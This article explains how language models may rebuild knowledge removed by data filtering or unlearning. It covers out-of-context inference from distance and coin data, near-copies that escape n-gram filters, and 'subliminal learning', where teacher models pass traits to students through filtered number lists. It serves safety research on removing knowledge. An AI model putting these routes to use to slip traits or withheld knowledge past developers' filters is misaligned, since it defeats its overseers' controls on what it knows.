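# Whether Language Models Can Reconstruct Knowledge Removed from Their Training Data

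## What it means to withhold knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Most of its knowledge of the world comes from those documents. Developers sometimes want a model to lack a piece of knowledge, such as a step in making a pathogen more dangerous or the address of a private person. They can remove the documents that state it before training, or they can train the model and then try to delete the knowledge. Either way, the model has still been trained on many related documents that don't state the knowledge, and it may be able to reconstruct the knowledge from them.

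In a harmless example from *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". The model could then name the place as Paris, although no training document had named it. A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, fits every point on a wide circle, but distances from several cities leave only one candidate.

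The identity of City 50337 serves as *withheld knowledge*, meaning a fact or capability that developers deleted from a trained model or whose explicit statements they removed from the training data. Here the researchers never wrote down the city's identity, which has the same effect as removing it. Each distance is an *indirect trace*, a piece of retained data that is evidence for the withheld knowledge but does not state it.

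### How a model comes to know something

Pretraining supplies more of a language model's knowledge than any other stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect and clean text from across the internet, then run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. The finished weights hold a broad range of information, but not as a list of entries. No single weight contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", so nobody can open the model and delete that sentence.

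Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and it also adjusts the model's weights. The model learned the distances to City 50337 through fine-tuning. It could use them to identify the city as Paris only because it had already learned the locations of Paris and the other cities during pretraining.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. While it answers, the model can use the text a user types or a document a search tool fetches, but neither affects the next conversation. Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and they can draw on it much as they draw on the prompt. Sometimes a model reaches a conclusion from material that appeared only in its training data. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, and the Paris answer is an example.

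*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change later. This is the main argument for keeping knowledge out of a model by changing the data before training starts.

### Filtering and unlearning

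*Data filtering* means removing documents, or parts of documents, before training a model on them. The developer chooses a *forget domain*, the subject matter the model should lack, and a *retain domain*, what it should keep. For a biology filter, the forget domain might be methods for enhancing viruses, and the retain domain everything else, including the rest of biology. Much of the work is deciding which material belongs in each domain.

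*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. The usual recipe, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trains the model further on two sets of examples at once and lowers a combined score:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on that material. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at what it should keep, and the number λ sets how heavily that damage counts. If the developer sets λ too low, the model also forgets much of what it should keep.

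The words "no longer has, or no longer shows" in the definition cover two different results. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a second model to judge each answer, and they rewarded answers that were readable and disclosed nothing about the target. A model can earn that reward either by losing the knowledge or by withholding it, and Zhao and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee full removal. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) centre their criticism of the field on this difference in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They separate *removal*, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely, and they find that most unlearning methods for generative models suppress outputs.

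Researchers judge unlearning against retraining from scratch with the data left out, which amounts to filtering after the fact. Retraining yields a *counterfactual model*, trained in the same way but without the data in question, which researchers can compare with the original. Cooper and colleagues note that the literature calls retraining the "gold standard", and they deliberately keep the quotation marks. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers will do it twice to remove a handful of facts. Their deeper objection is that retraining directly removes only what they call observed information, the data a model is trained on, and not latent information, which no document presents but which a model can derive from the patterns it has learned.

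A developer who filters the training data can guarantee that the model was not trained on the removed documents, but the remaining documents may still imply the withheld knowledge. The developer can instead try to suppress that implied knowledge in the model, but without a guarantee that this will work.

### Three meanings of "removing knowledge"

Removing a piece of knowledge can mean deleting the sentences that state it, deleting all direct and indirect evidence for it, or making the model unable to use it. Discussions of unlearning easily switch between these meanings, and a developer can delete the sentences without doing either of the other two.

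*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Suppose a model's knowledge is built from six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat, and a big striped cat is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer then deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, leaving the model as if it had never learned it. All six features survive, because the definitions of cat and zebra use them, and they can still be combined into a big striped cat. The animal is therefore still in the *deductive closure* of what remains, meaning the set of all facts that follow from the retained facts by the given rules. The deletion removed only the link between that combination and the word "tiger". To remove the combination too, the developer would have to delete "striped", which would also remove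 the concept of a zebra.

The example is a diagram, not an experiment, and it makes recombination look easier than it may be for a real model. Cooper and colleagues describe a real system, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set therefore contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce recognisable images of him because people had licensed their own holiday photographs, some from Disney World, with the character in them. This shows that removing one set of documents need not remove the knowledge. But the pictures were selected by licence, not by subject, and a photograph of a person in a Mickey costume shows almost directly what Mickey looks like. The case is better evidence about where to draw the boundary of a filter than about inference from faint hints.

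Cooper and colleagues point out that a model that has seen many other telephone numbers could still produce a deleted one. This is a weaker example of reconstruction, because a model that can write digits can write any number without knowing whose it is. Deleting the statements of a fact comes closest to deleting all the evidence for it when the fact is arbitrary, like a telephone number, since hardly anything else implies it. Cooper and colleagues also observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all of that chemistry would badly damage the model. How much evidence for a fact remains after its explicit statements are removed therefore depends on how closely the fact is tied to others that the model must keep.

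Library scientists knew well before language models that separate documents can jointly imply something none of them states. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how the information scientist Don Swanson compared two bodies of medical writing by hand in 1986. One showed that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold shuts off blood flow to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump. The other showed that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients, which no publication had stated. A controlled trial with 32 patients, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), later found that fish oil delayed attacks in people who had only Raynaud's, but not in those who also had another disease. Someone who tried in 1986 to remove every claim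 that fish oil helps with Raynaud's syndrome from the medical literature would have found nothing to delete.

Whether a model can use knowledge is a separate question from whether its weights encode it. A company can filter a model's outputs to block every answer about a topic while the weights still encode that topic. Cooper and colleagues add that such a filter usually needs information about what it blocks. For example, a system that refuses to draw Spiderman must be able to recognise him. Conversely, a model with no trace of a subject in its weights could still reason about it competently once a user explains it.

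### Five ways back

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter let through. Answering it requires knowing the *residual inferable knowledge*, the part of the withheld knowledge that a model can still work out from what it was allowed to learn. Withheld knowledge can return by five routes.

- Missed fragments: the filter overlooks copies, near-copies or short pieces of the text it targets, and the model learns from those, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* when retrained models completed some deleted passages word for word.
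- Inference over many documents: the model infers an unstated fact from training documents that each give partial evidence, as with City 50337, which researchers call *inductive out-of-context reasoning*.
- Deduction from retained facts: the model combines a few facts that together entail the missing one, so that "Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday" and "Susan lives in Philadelphia" yield Carlos's whereabouts on Thursday.
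- Explicit reasoning: the model works the idea out step by step in a chain of thought, which is what Zhao and colleagues asked of models after suppressing their recall of well-known algorithms.
- Transfer from related data: the model applies to the forget domain patterns it learned elsewhere, as when training on the records of similar people lets it guess the health of someone whose own records the developer deleted.

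A perfect filter for forbidden sentences would close off only the missed fragments on this list, because the other routes run through documents that the developer had good reason to keep. The routes can also combine. For instance, a model might infer a general rule from scattered documents during training, then apply it in a chain of thought when a user asks a question.

### When someone supplies the knowledge

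In a sixth case, the model answers from a passage that a user pasted into the prompt or a search tool fetched. It reconstructs nothing, though its answer can look the same as in the other cases. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". In their example, a user tells the model that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can immediately reason about tigers. They point out that even exact unlearning does not prevent this, since a model that was never trained on a concept can still use a definition of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a standing limit of filtering, because curating the data restricts what a model knows but does not stop it from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

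For this reason researchers use two kinds of test. In a *closed-book test* the model answers from its own knowledge, and in an *open-book test* the prompt includes the relevant passage. A model trained on filtered data can fail a question closed-book and answer it open-book. The open-book answer shows that the model can read and reason about the subject, but it isn't evidence that the withheld knowledge survived in the weights or that the model rebuilt it.

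The boundary is less sharp when a prompt supplies only part of the missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues gave their models either no hint, a high-level hint about the approach, or a step-by-step explanation of the algorithm in ordinary language. A model that succeeds after reading the step-by-step explanation has mostly followed instructions. A model that succeeds with a high-level hint has worked out some of the algorithm itself, but it is hard to say how much. Success with no hint is the best evidence that a model reconstructed the algorithm, provided that the unlearning had removed it.

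## Fragments, near-copies and model-written text that filters miss

Of the five routes, missed fragments require the least of a model, which doesn't have to infer the withheld knowledge when some of it is still in the training data. A filter removes text that matches its rule, but a model can often learn the same thing from text that falls just outside the rule.

### Matching by n-grams

The usual way to find copies of a text in a large collection is to compare *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). If each word counts as one token, the phrase "the accused shall enjoy the right" contains four 3-grams, from "the accused shall" to "enjoy the right". In a strict version of this comparison, two texts match if they share even one n-gram. A large n finds only long copied stretches, while a small n also finds altered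 copies but picks up unrelated texts that happen to use the same phrase.

Developers have often looked for matching runs of text to check whether test questions leaked into training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, compared 8-grams and recommended n-gram matching as a sanity check. Llama 3's developers also compared runs of eight tokens, and GPT-4's developers compared runs of 50 characters.

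### Deleting passages and retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the same rule as a filter. They trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch in four sizes, each on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They listed the 50-token passages it completed, then slid a 50-token window across the whole training set and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with a listed passage. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same test.

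With n set to 50, this filter removes only exact copies of a whole passage. With n set to 5, it removes any window that contains five consecutive tokens from any listed passage. The last four columns of the table give the share of deleted passages that the retrained model still completed word for word.

| Model size (parameters) | Passages deleted | n = 50 | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
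| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The 40% figure does not apply to deleted text in general, because Liu and colleagues chose passages that the first model could already recite. Models tend to recite text that occurs on the web in many versions, so the result would probably be different for a paragraph from an obscure report.

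The stricter filters work much better, but the strictest one removes much of the training data. Exact matching removed about 0.05% of the training tokens, and the 10-gram filter removed 1.6%. The 5-gram filter removed 31%, because short phrases recur so often. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, moving from 10-grams to 5-grams cut the share of passages that survived from 2.6% to 1.1%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the surviving completions to shorter overlaps and near-copies that escaped the filter. One deleted passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. Other pages quoted the same sentence with an ellipsis in the middle, or with "state" in lower case, and exact matching misses such copies. Some near-copies came from websites that fill in a template, such as an essay-selling page that repeats one advertisement with a different essay title each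 time. The search for near-copies took so much computation that the researchers ran it for only six of the surviving passages, but they found near-copies of all six.

The other explanation is that some text is predictable enough for a model to continue without having seen it. Among the passages that survived the 5-gram filter were the ten times table, an alphabetical index and a list of numbered headings. Liu and colleagues measured the share of surviving passages that the original GPT-2 could complete, and the share that a model trained on a separate part of the web collection could. They also asked another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which passages merely continued a pattern. All three shares rose as the filter became stricter. None of these measures isolates predictability, since famous text also appears in other collections.

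A few survivors fit neither explanation neatly. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, in which the retrained model supplied the dates for Jefferson and Madison. It could not have worked out those dates by continuing a pattern. Presumably it learned them from pages that gave the same facts in a different layout, so the filter removed one wording of the facts but left the facts themselves in the training data.

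Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model had produced by anything more creative than copying near-duplicates or continuing patterns. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, so the finding is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do with the same remaining text. In a separate experiment, they showed that someone can deliberately evade n-gram matching by fine-tuning a model on altered versions of a text that share no n-grams with the original.

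*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-matching test on a different model. Bordt and Pawelczyk picked 1,000 passages that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete, and replaced every exact copy in the training data with other text. They then trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. It completed 74.4% of the deleted passages, nearly twice the share that Liu and colleagues had found. The type of text may account for the difference, because many of the passages that OLMo-2-1B could recite were software licences and website boilerplate. The same licence appears with different years and copyright holders, so a filter that deletes a passage beginning "Copyright 2013" leaves the 2014 version in place.

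The run also contained nine other experiments, and Bordt and Pawelczyk scanned the text added for those to make sure it did not put a deleted passage back. Their result confirms that exact matching is a poor filter for widely copied text, but they did not try smaller values of n, so it doesn't test the low rates that Liu and colleagues measured with stricter rules.

### The French in GPT-2's English data

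A model can also learn a skill from fragments that a filter misses. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages after removing those that were not in English. Radford and colleagues then tested it on translation, with a few example pairs in the prompt to indicate the task. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems built to learn translation without translated examples, though the best of those reached 33.5. GPT-2 did better into English because it could write a fluent English sentence from a partial understanding of the French.

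The result surprised Radford and colleagues, who then ran a language detector on the data. They found 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000 of the data and some 500 times less than the French collections researchers normally used for this purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes this French as short strings inside English documents, such as a French saying that an English speaker introduces and then quotes. A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages keeps pages like that. Catching every such string would mean discarding a great deal of English, which is one reason Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead.

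Non-English text also got into other English collections. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector on each line of six collections and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. One was OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. According to its Hugging Face dataset page, a language detector had already removed non-English pages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the OpenWebText lines that their own detector flagged and found that 175 were entirely in another language.

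They also compared the amount of text in each language with how well models handled that language. For RoBERTa, which was trained mostly on web text, the rank correlation was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the task. The correlation was weaker for BERT and T5, probably because they break unfamiliar scripts into tokens badly. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain a model on text they had verified as purely English, so they could not show that the models' ability in other languages would disappear without the leaked lines.

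*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports cross-lingual abilities in models that each trained on a single language. The researchers sampled 5,000 lines from each training collection and found at most 0.1% English in the nine languages of their main analysis, which they consider too little to explain the abilities. If they are right, models can align languages through structure that the languages share, and a perfect language filter would not prevent it. However, a small percentage does not rule out stray English as the explanation, because it can still be a lot of text in a large collection. French made up only about 0.025% of GPT-2's data, but that came to 10 megabytes.

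### Text written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and they can filter that text for unwanted subjects too. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another despite such filtering, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to love a certain animal. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Next, they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction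 about the animal. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and collect 100 answers to each.

In one of these experiments, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4%. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format filter of Cloud and colleagues had discarded 23% to 38% of the number data, so the trait got through a strict filter.

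Vo and colleagues then extended the experiment to a chain of models, each starting as a fresh copy of the same base model. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, a first student on the teacher's filtered numbers, and each later student on numbers from the student before it. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the base model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. They picked two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

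#### Why a shared starting point matters

In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the trait passed only if the teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which researchers call a *steering vector*. The shift affects everything the teacher writes, including the numbers it picks. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, the easiest adjustment is to shift its own activity in the same direction. In a copy of the same model, that direction also produces a liking for cats.

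Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they left out the instruction and added the direction by hand, the student still picked up the trait. They also tested two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as one would expect if each model has its own internal code.

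Subliminal learning therefore differs from inference. Any person or model with a map could use the distances to City 50337 as evidence about Paris. The teacher's numbers offer no such evidence about owls. They carry a trace of how one particular model works, which the student picks up by imitation, without drawing any conclusion about the teacher.

The effect is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's preference for each of 30 related options, such as colours or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Such an imprecise effect could hardly transmit an exact procedure or a telephone number.

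Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. It appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It was also weaker when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training. With an empty prompt, the wolf-trained student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

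Changing a model's prompt can hide a trait without removing it. When Vo and colleagues took away the default system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every question. A closed-book test that uses only one prompt could miss knowledge in the same way.

All of these experiments concern preferences, and none passed on a withheld fact or a dangerous skill. However, Zhao and Zhong cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová in which a student model learned something about examples that its teacher had memorised and the student had never seen. The need for a shared base removes much of the risk for a model trained from scratch on filtered data, because an unfiltered teacher would normally start from different weights. The risk is greater with unlearning, because a developer who trains the unlearned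 model on text written by the original is using two models that share a base. These studies did not test whether deleted knowledge would return that way. A shared base may not be strictly necessary either, since Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary prose, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models of different design.

### What a better matching rule would change

Much of what Liu and colleagues found comes from a fault in the rule that developers can fix. If they ignore capitalization and punctuation, or count the edits between two passages, they can catch the altered copies of the Sixth Amendment. OpenWebText's developers used a looser rule of this kind, splitting each document into 5-grams and removing documents that were more than 50% similar to another. This catches pages that differ only in a date, but it misses a paragraph copied into a long page about something else.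 Catching that paragraph, or GPT-2's stray French, requires a filter that works on lines or tokens.

Comparing wording more carefully does not help when two texts have no wording in common. A translated passage may share no n-gram with the original, and *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training on test material in another language can raise a model's scores significantly while current detection methods miss it. Facts such as the presidents' dates can be phrased in too many ways for any list of forbidden passages to cover. To remove them, a developer needs a classifier that recognises the subject of a text, perhaps combined with training methods that still work when the classifier makes mistakes. The teacher's number lists have no subject to recognise, so the developer guards against them by knowing which model wrote the training text and whether that model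 shares a base with the student.

A subject classifier would also let through the distances to City 50337, since each is an ordinary statement about how far apart two places are.

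## Inferring an unstated fact from many training documents

Treutlein and colleagues designed the City 50337 experiment with filtered training data in mind. In *Connecting the Dots*, they suggest that a filter could leave evidence for a hazardous fact in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, and they ask whether a model could infer the fact from that evidence during training, without writing out any reasoning. A developer would have trouble noticing this inference, because neither the documents nor the model's output would contain the steps that led to the fact.

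### The set-up and the baseline

All the experiments share one design. The researchers pick a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city or the bias of a coin. One procedure, φ_T, turns z into training documents d₁ to dₙ, and another, φ_E, turns it into a set of test questions Q:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". A model shows inductive out-of-context reasoning if it infers z from the documents during training and then uses it to answer the questions. The prompt must not contain any of the documents, and the questions must differ from them in form so that the model can't answer by continuing a pattern it practised in training. For City 50337, φ_T produces distances, while φ_E produces questions about the city's country or food. Some questions ask for z directly.

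A model asked to name an unknown city may guess Paris correctly just because Paris is famous. Comparing it with an untrained model doesn't rule this out, because the untrained model usually refuses to answer questions about an unfamiliar city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a baseline that measures how often the trained model gives the right answer for one hidden value when asked about a different one. If the model says "Paris" for City 50337 and just as often for the other numbered cities, its score equals the baseline and it has not learned which city the number stands for. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they used the untrained model's score as the baseline, because that model does pick an option.

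They built five tasks on this design.

| Task | Hidden value | A training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS gave heads | Is KLS more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What is the Python code for f? |
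| Mixture of functions | The rules in use are x − 1 and 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which rules could be in use? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X2 + X3 + X1 is odd | What is the value of X2? |

### How distances identify a city

Suppose one document states that City 50337 is 9,400 km from Quito. All the points at that distance form a circle on the globe. Another document states that the city is 6,100 km from Kampala, which gives a second circle, and the two circles cross at only two points. Quito and Kampala both lie almost on the equator, so the crossing points are mirror images north and south of it. The northern point is Paris, and the southern one is open ocean south-west of Cape Town. A third document gives the city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The ocean point is about 10,300 km from Sydney, so the city must be Paris.

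In the real documents, Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the model could not match a figure it had memorised in pretraining, and rounded the result to the nearest hundred kilometres. Three such distances narrow the location only to an area that contains both Paris and Brussels. But the errors largely cancel out over many documents. The training set included distances from each hidden place to 500 cities, and a perfect calculation using all of them would locate the place to within roughly ten kilometres.

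GPT-3.5 was much less precise. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,045 documents for each of five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). The documents gave distances and compass directions to reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby towns could not reveal the answer. The model's estimates of distances to faraway cities not in the training set were off by 283 km on average, but it still named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. It assigned a probability of 57% to the correct local dish among five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries.

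A model with errors that large could hardly single out Paris among the towns of northern France by geography alone. The fine-tuned models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. They also relied on a preference for famous places acquired in pretraining. When the hidden city was Ankara, they answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56% comes from cases where the model's prior expectations favoured the correct answer. A withheld detail may well be less familiar than the alternatives. If the retained documents pointed to an unusual variant of a laboratory procedure, a model might still give the textbook version.

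### Why two coins take 122 flips to tell apart

Each document in the coin task reported the result of a single flip. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the rest, and the researchers tested whether the model could identify which percentage applied in its run.

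A single flip is weak evidence. Heads is 0.8/0.7, or 8/7, times as likely from an 80% coin as from a 70% coin, and tails is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, times as likely. If the two coins are equally probable at the start, the odds in favour of the 80% coin after some flips are:

odds = (8/7)^(number of heads) × (2/3)^(number of tails)

One head raises the odds in favour of the 80% coin from 1 to only about 1.14. After ten flips, someone who always picks the more probable coin will still be wrong about 35% of the time. After 122 flips, the odds favour the 80% coin if there are at least 92 heads. A 70% coin averages about 85 heads but reaches 92 in roughly 11% of attempts, while an 80% coin averages about 98 and falls short of 92 in roughly 9%. The average error is just under 10%, which is why Treutlein and colleagues give 122 as the smallest number of flips for 90% confidence, and 200 for 95%.

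The models had 1,500 documents about each coin, more than enough to infer its bias. Yet all of them preferred the answer "80%", whichever coin they had trained on. The preference was stronger in models trained on the 80% coin, and the researchers could use its strength to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. The models had therefore learned the difference between the coins, although their preferred answers didn't show it. Models trained on an 80% coin also exaggerated its bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time, possibly because of how OpenAI had earlier trained them as chat assistants.

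The same arithmetic explains the mistake about Ankara. If Istanbul starts out much more probable, the distances have to provide enough evidence to reverse that. The arithmetic also limits even the most capable reasoner. If a filter left only ten reports of this coin, no model could reliably tell 70% from 80%, whereas three accurate distances are enough to find Paris. How much a model can infer after filtering therefore depends partly on how much each remaining document reveals.

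### Functions, mixtures and parity

In the functions task, GPT-3.5 had to learn 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down, each with a meaningless six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training documents gave the output of one function for one input. After training, the model could write correct Python code for most of the simple functions, but it had more difficulty with functions that multiply and then add, such as −5x + 3.

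The model could also supply an input that would produce a given output of a function. Earlier research had found a "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" could not answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their models avoided it because they had already learned to invert simple arithmetic during pretraining.

The model may have met rules like x + 14 so often in pretraining that it only had to recognise them, so the researchers also trained it on addition and subtraction with constants of up to 1,000. It could write out even x + 883, which is unlikely to be a familiar function. However, it wrote x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and almost never x + 5, for which it often gave x + 2 or x + 3. It had evidently learned that the function added a small number, but it could not state which one.

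The model was weak at combining what it had learned. It beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, and by 20 when it had to add or subtract two outputs. It did this poorly even though the researchers had trained it on both tasks with eight other functions, the only time they gave a model practice on a kind of test question. Deduction from stored facts also requires combining two pieces of knowledge, so a model that has inferred each piece may still fail to make the deduction.

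The functions, coins and cities all had labels, such as "City 50337", that tied their documents together. Real documents about a withheld fact don't share a label like that. For the mixture task, the researchers chose two of five functions, and each document gave three inputs and outputs from one of the two without naming it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, but they beat the baseline both at this and at saying how many functions there were. A model can evidently use a pattern to make good predictions and still be bad at stating it. Even in this task, the model had some help because every document had the same unusual format.

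Parity is difficult for another reason, which is that a single document usually doesn't reveal any of the unknown values. There were eight unknowns, each equal to 0 or 1, and each document recorded whether a sum of four to six of them was odd or even. One document rules out half of the 256 possible combinations, a second independent document leaves 64, and eight independent documents leave only one, which a logician could find on paper. After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model also beat the baseline. The smaller one was better at stating the values, and the larger one was better at using them in short programs.

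### Fine-tuning against prompting, and GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned on them and asked it the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 barely helped. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden values during training. If GPT-3.5 could not work out the values from documents in its prompt, the fine-tuned models probably weren't working them out by recalling the documents at test time.

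The design of the comparison favours fine-tuning, however. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected fine-tuning to work, and did not try to improve the prompts. They also did not let the model reason in writing about the documents, which would probably help a lot with tasks such as parity. GPT-4o, a later model, did better than GPT-3.5 on the cities task when the documents were in the prompt, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

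GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both models trained on (the researchers left out functions because of the cost). On cities, part of the reason was that GPT-4 learned the distances better, with an error of about 180 km. On coins, mixtures and parity, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered the test questions better, so it inferred more from what it had learned. However, it was no better at telling a coin with a 70% bias from one with an 80% bias. These results only suggest that the ability grows with size, because they come from just two models, whose design OpenAI has not disclosed. They also don't show whether larger models recover more from filtered data.

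### Recognising something from its description

In *Connecting the Dots*, the model had to infer what the clues in its training data described. Other experiments put the description in the training data and provide the clues later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces research on out-of-context reasoning back to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that answers in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

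In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson tested whether a model could reason in the other direction, from German answers to the chatbot's name. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation of an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on written descriptions of Pangolin and two other invented chatbots, and checked that no description contained an example of the behaviour. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name.

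GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time after seeing Pangolin's German replies, up from 49% before it saw any replies. It failed to identify Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. It became less likely to say "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's replies. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o over seven rounds, each using replies with more words that began with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The model with the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less and less after the second round. The descriptions seem to have made the behaviour easier to train, though it is unclear whether the model was recognising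 Axolotl throughout.

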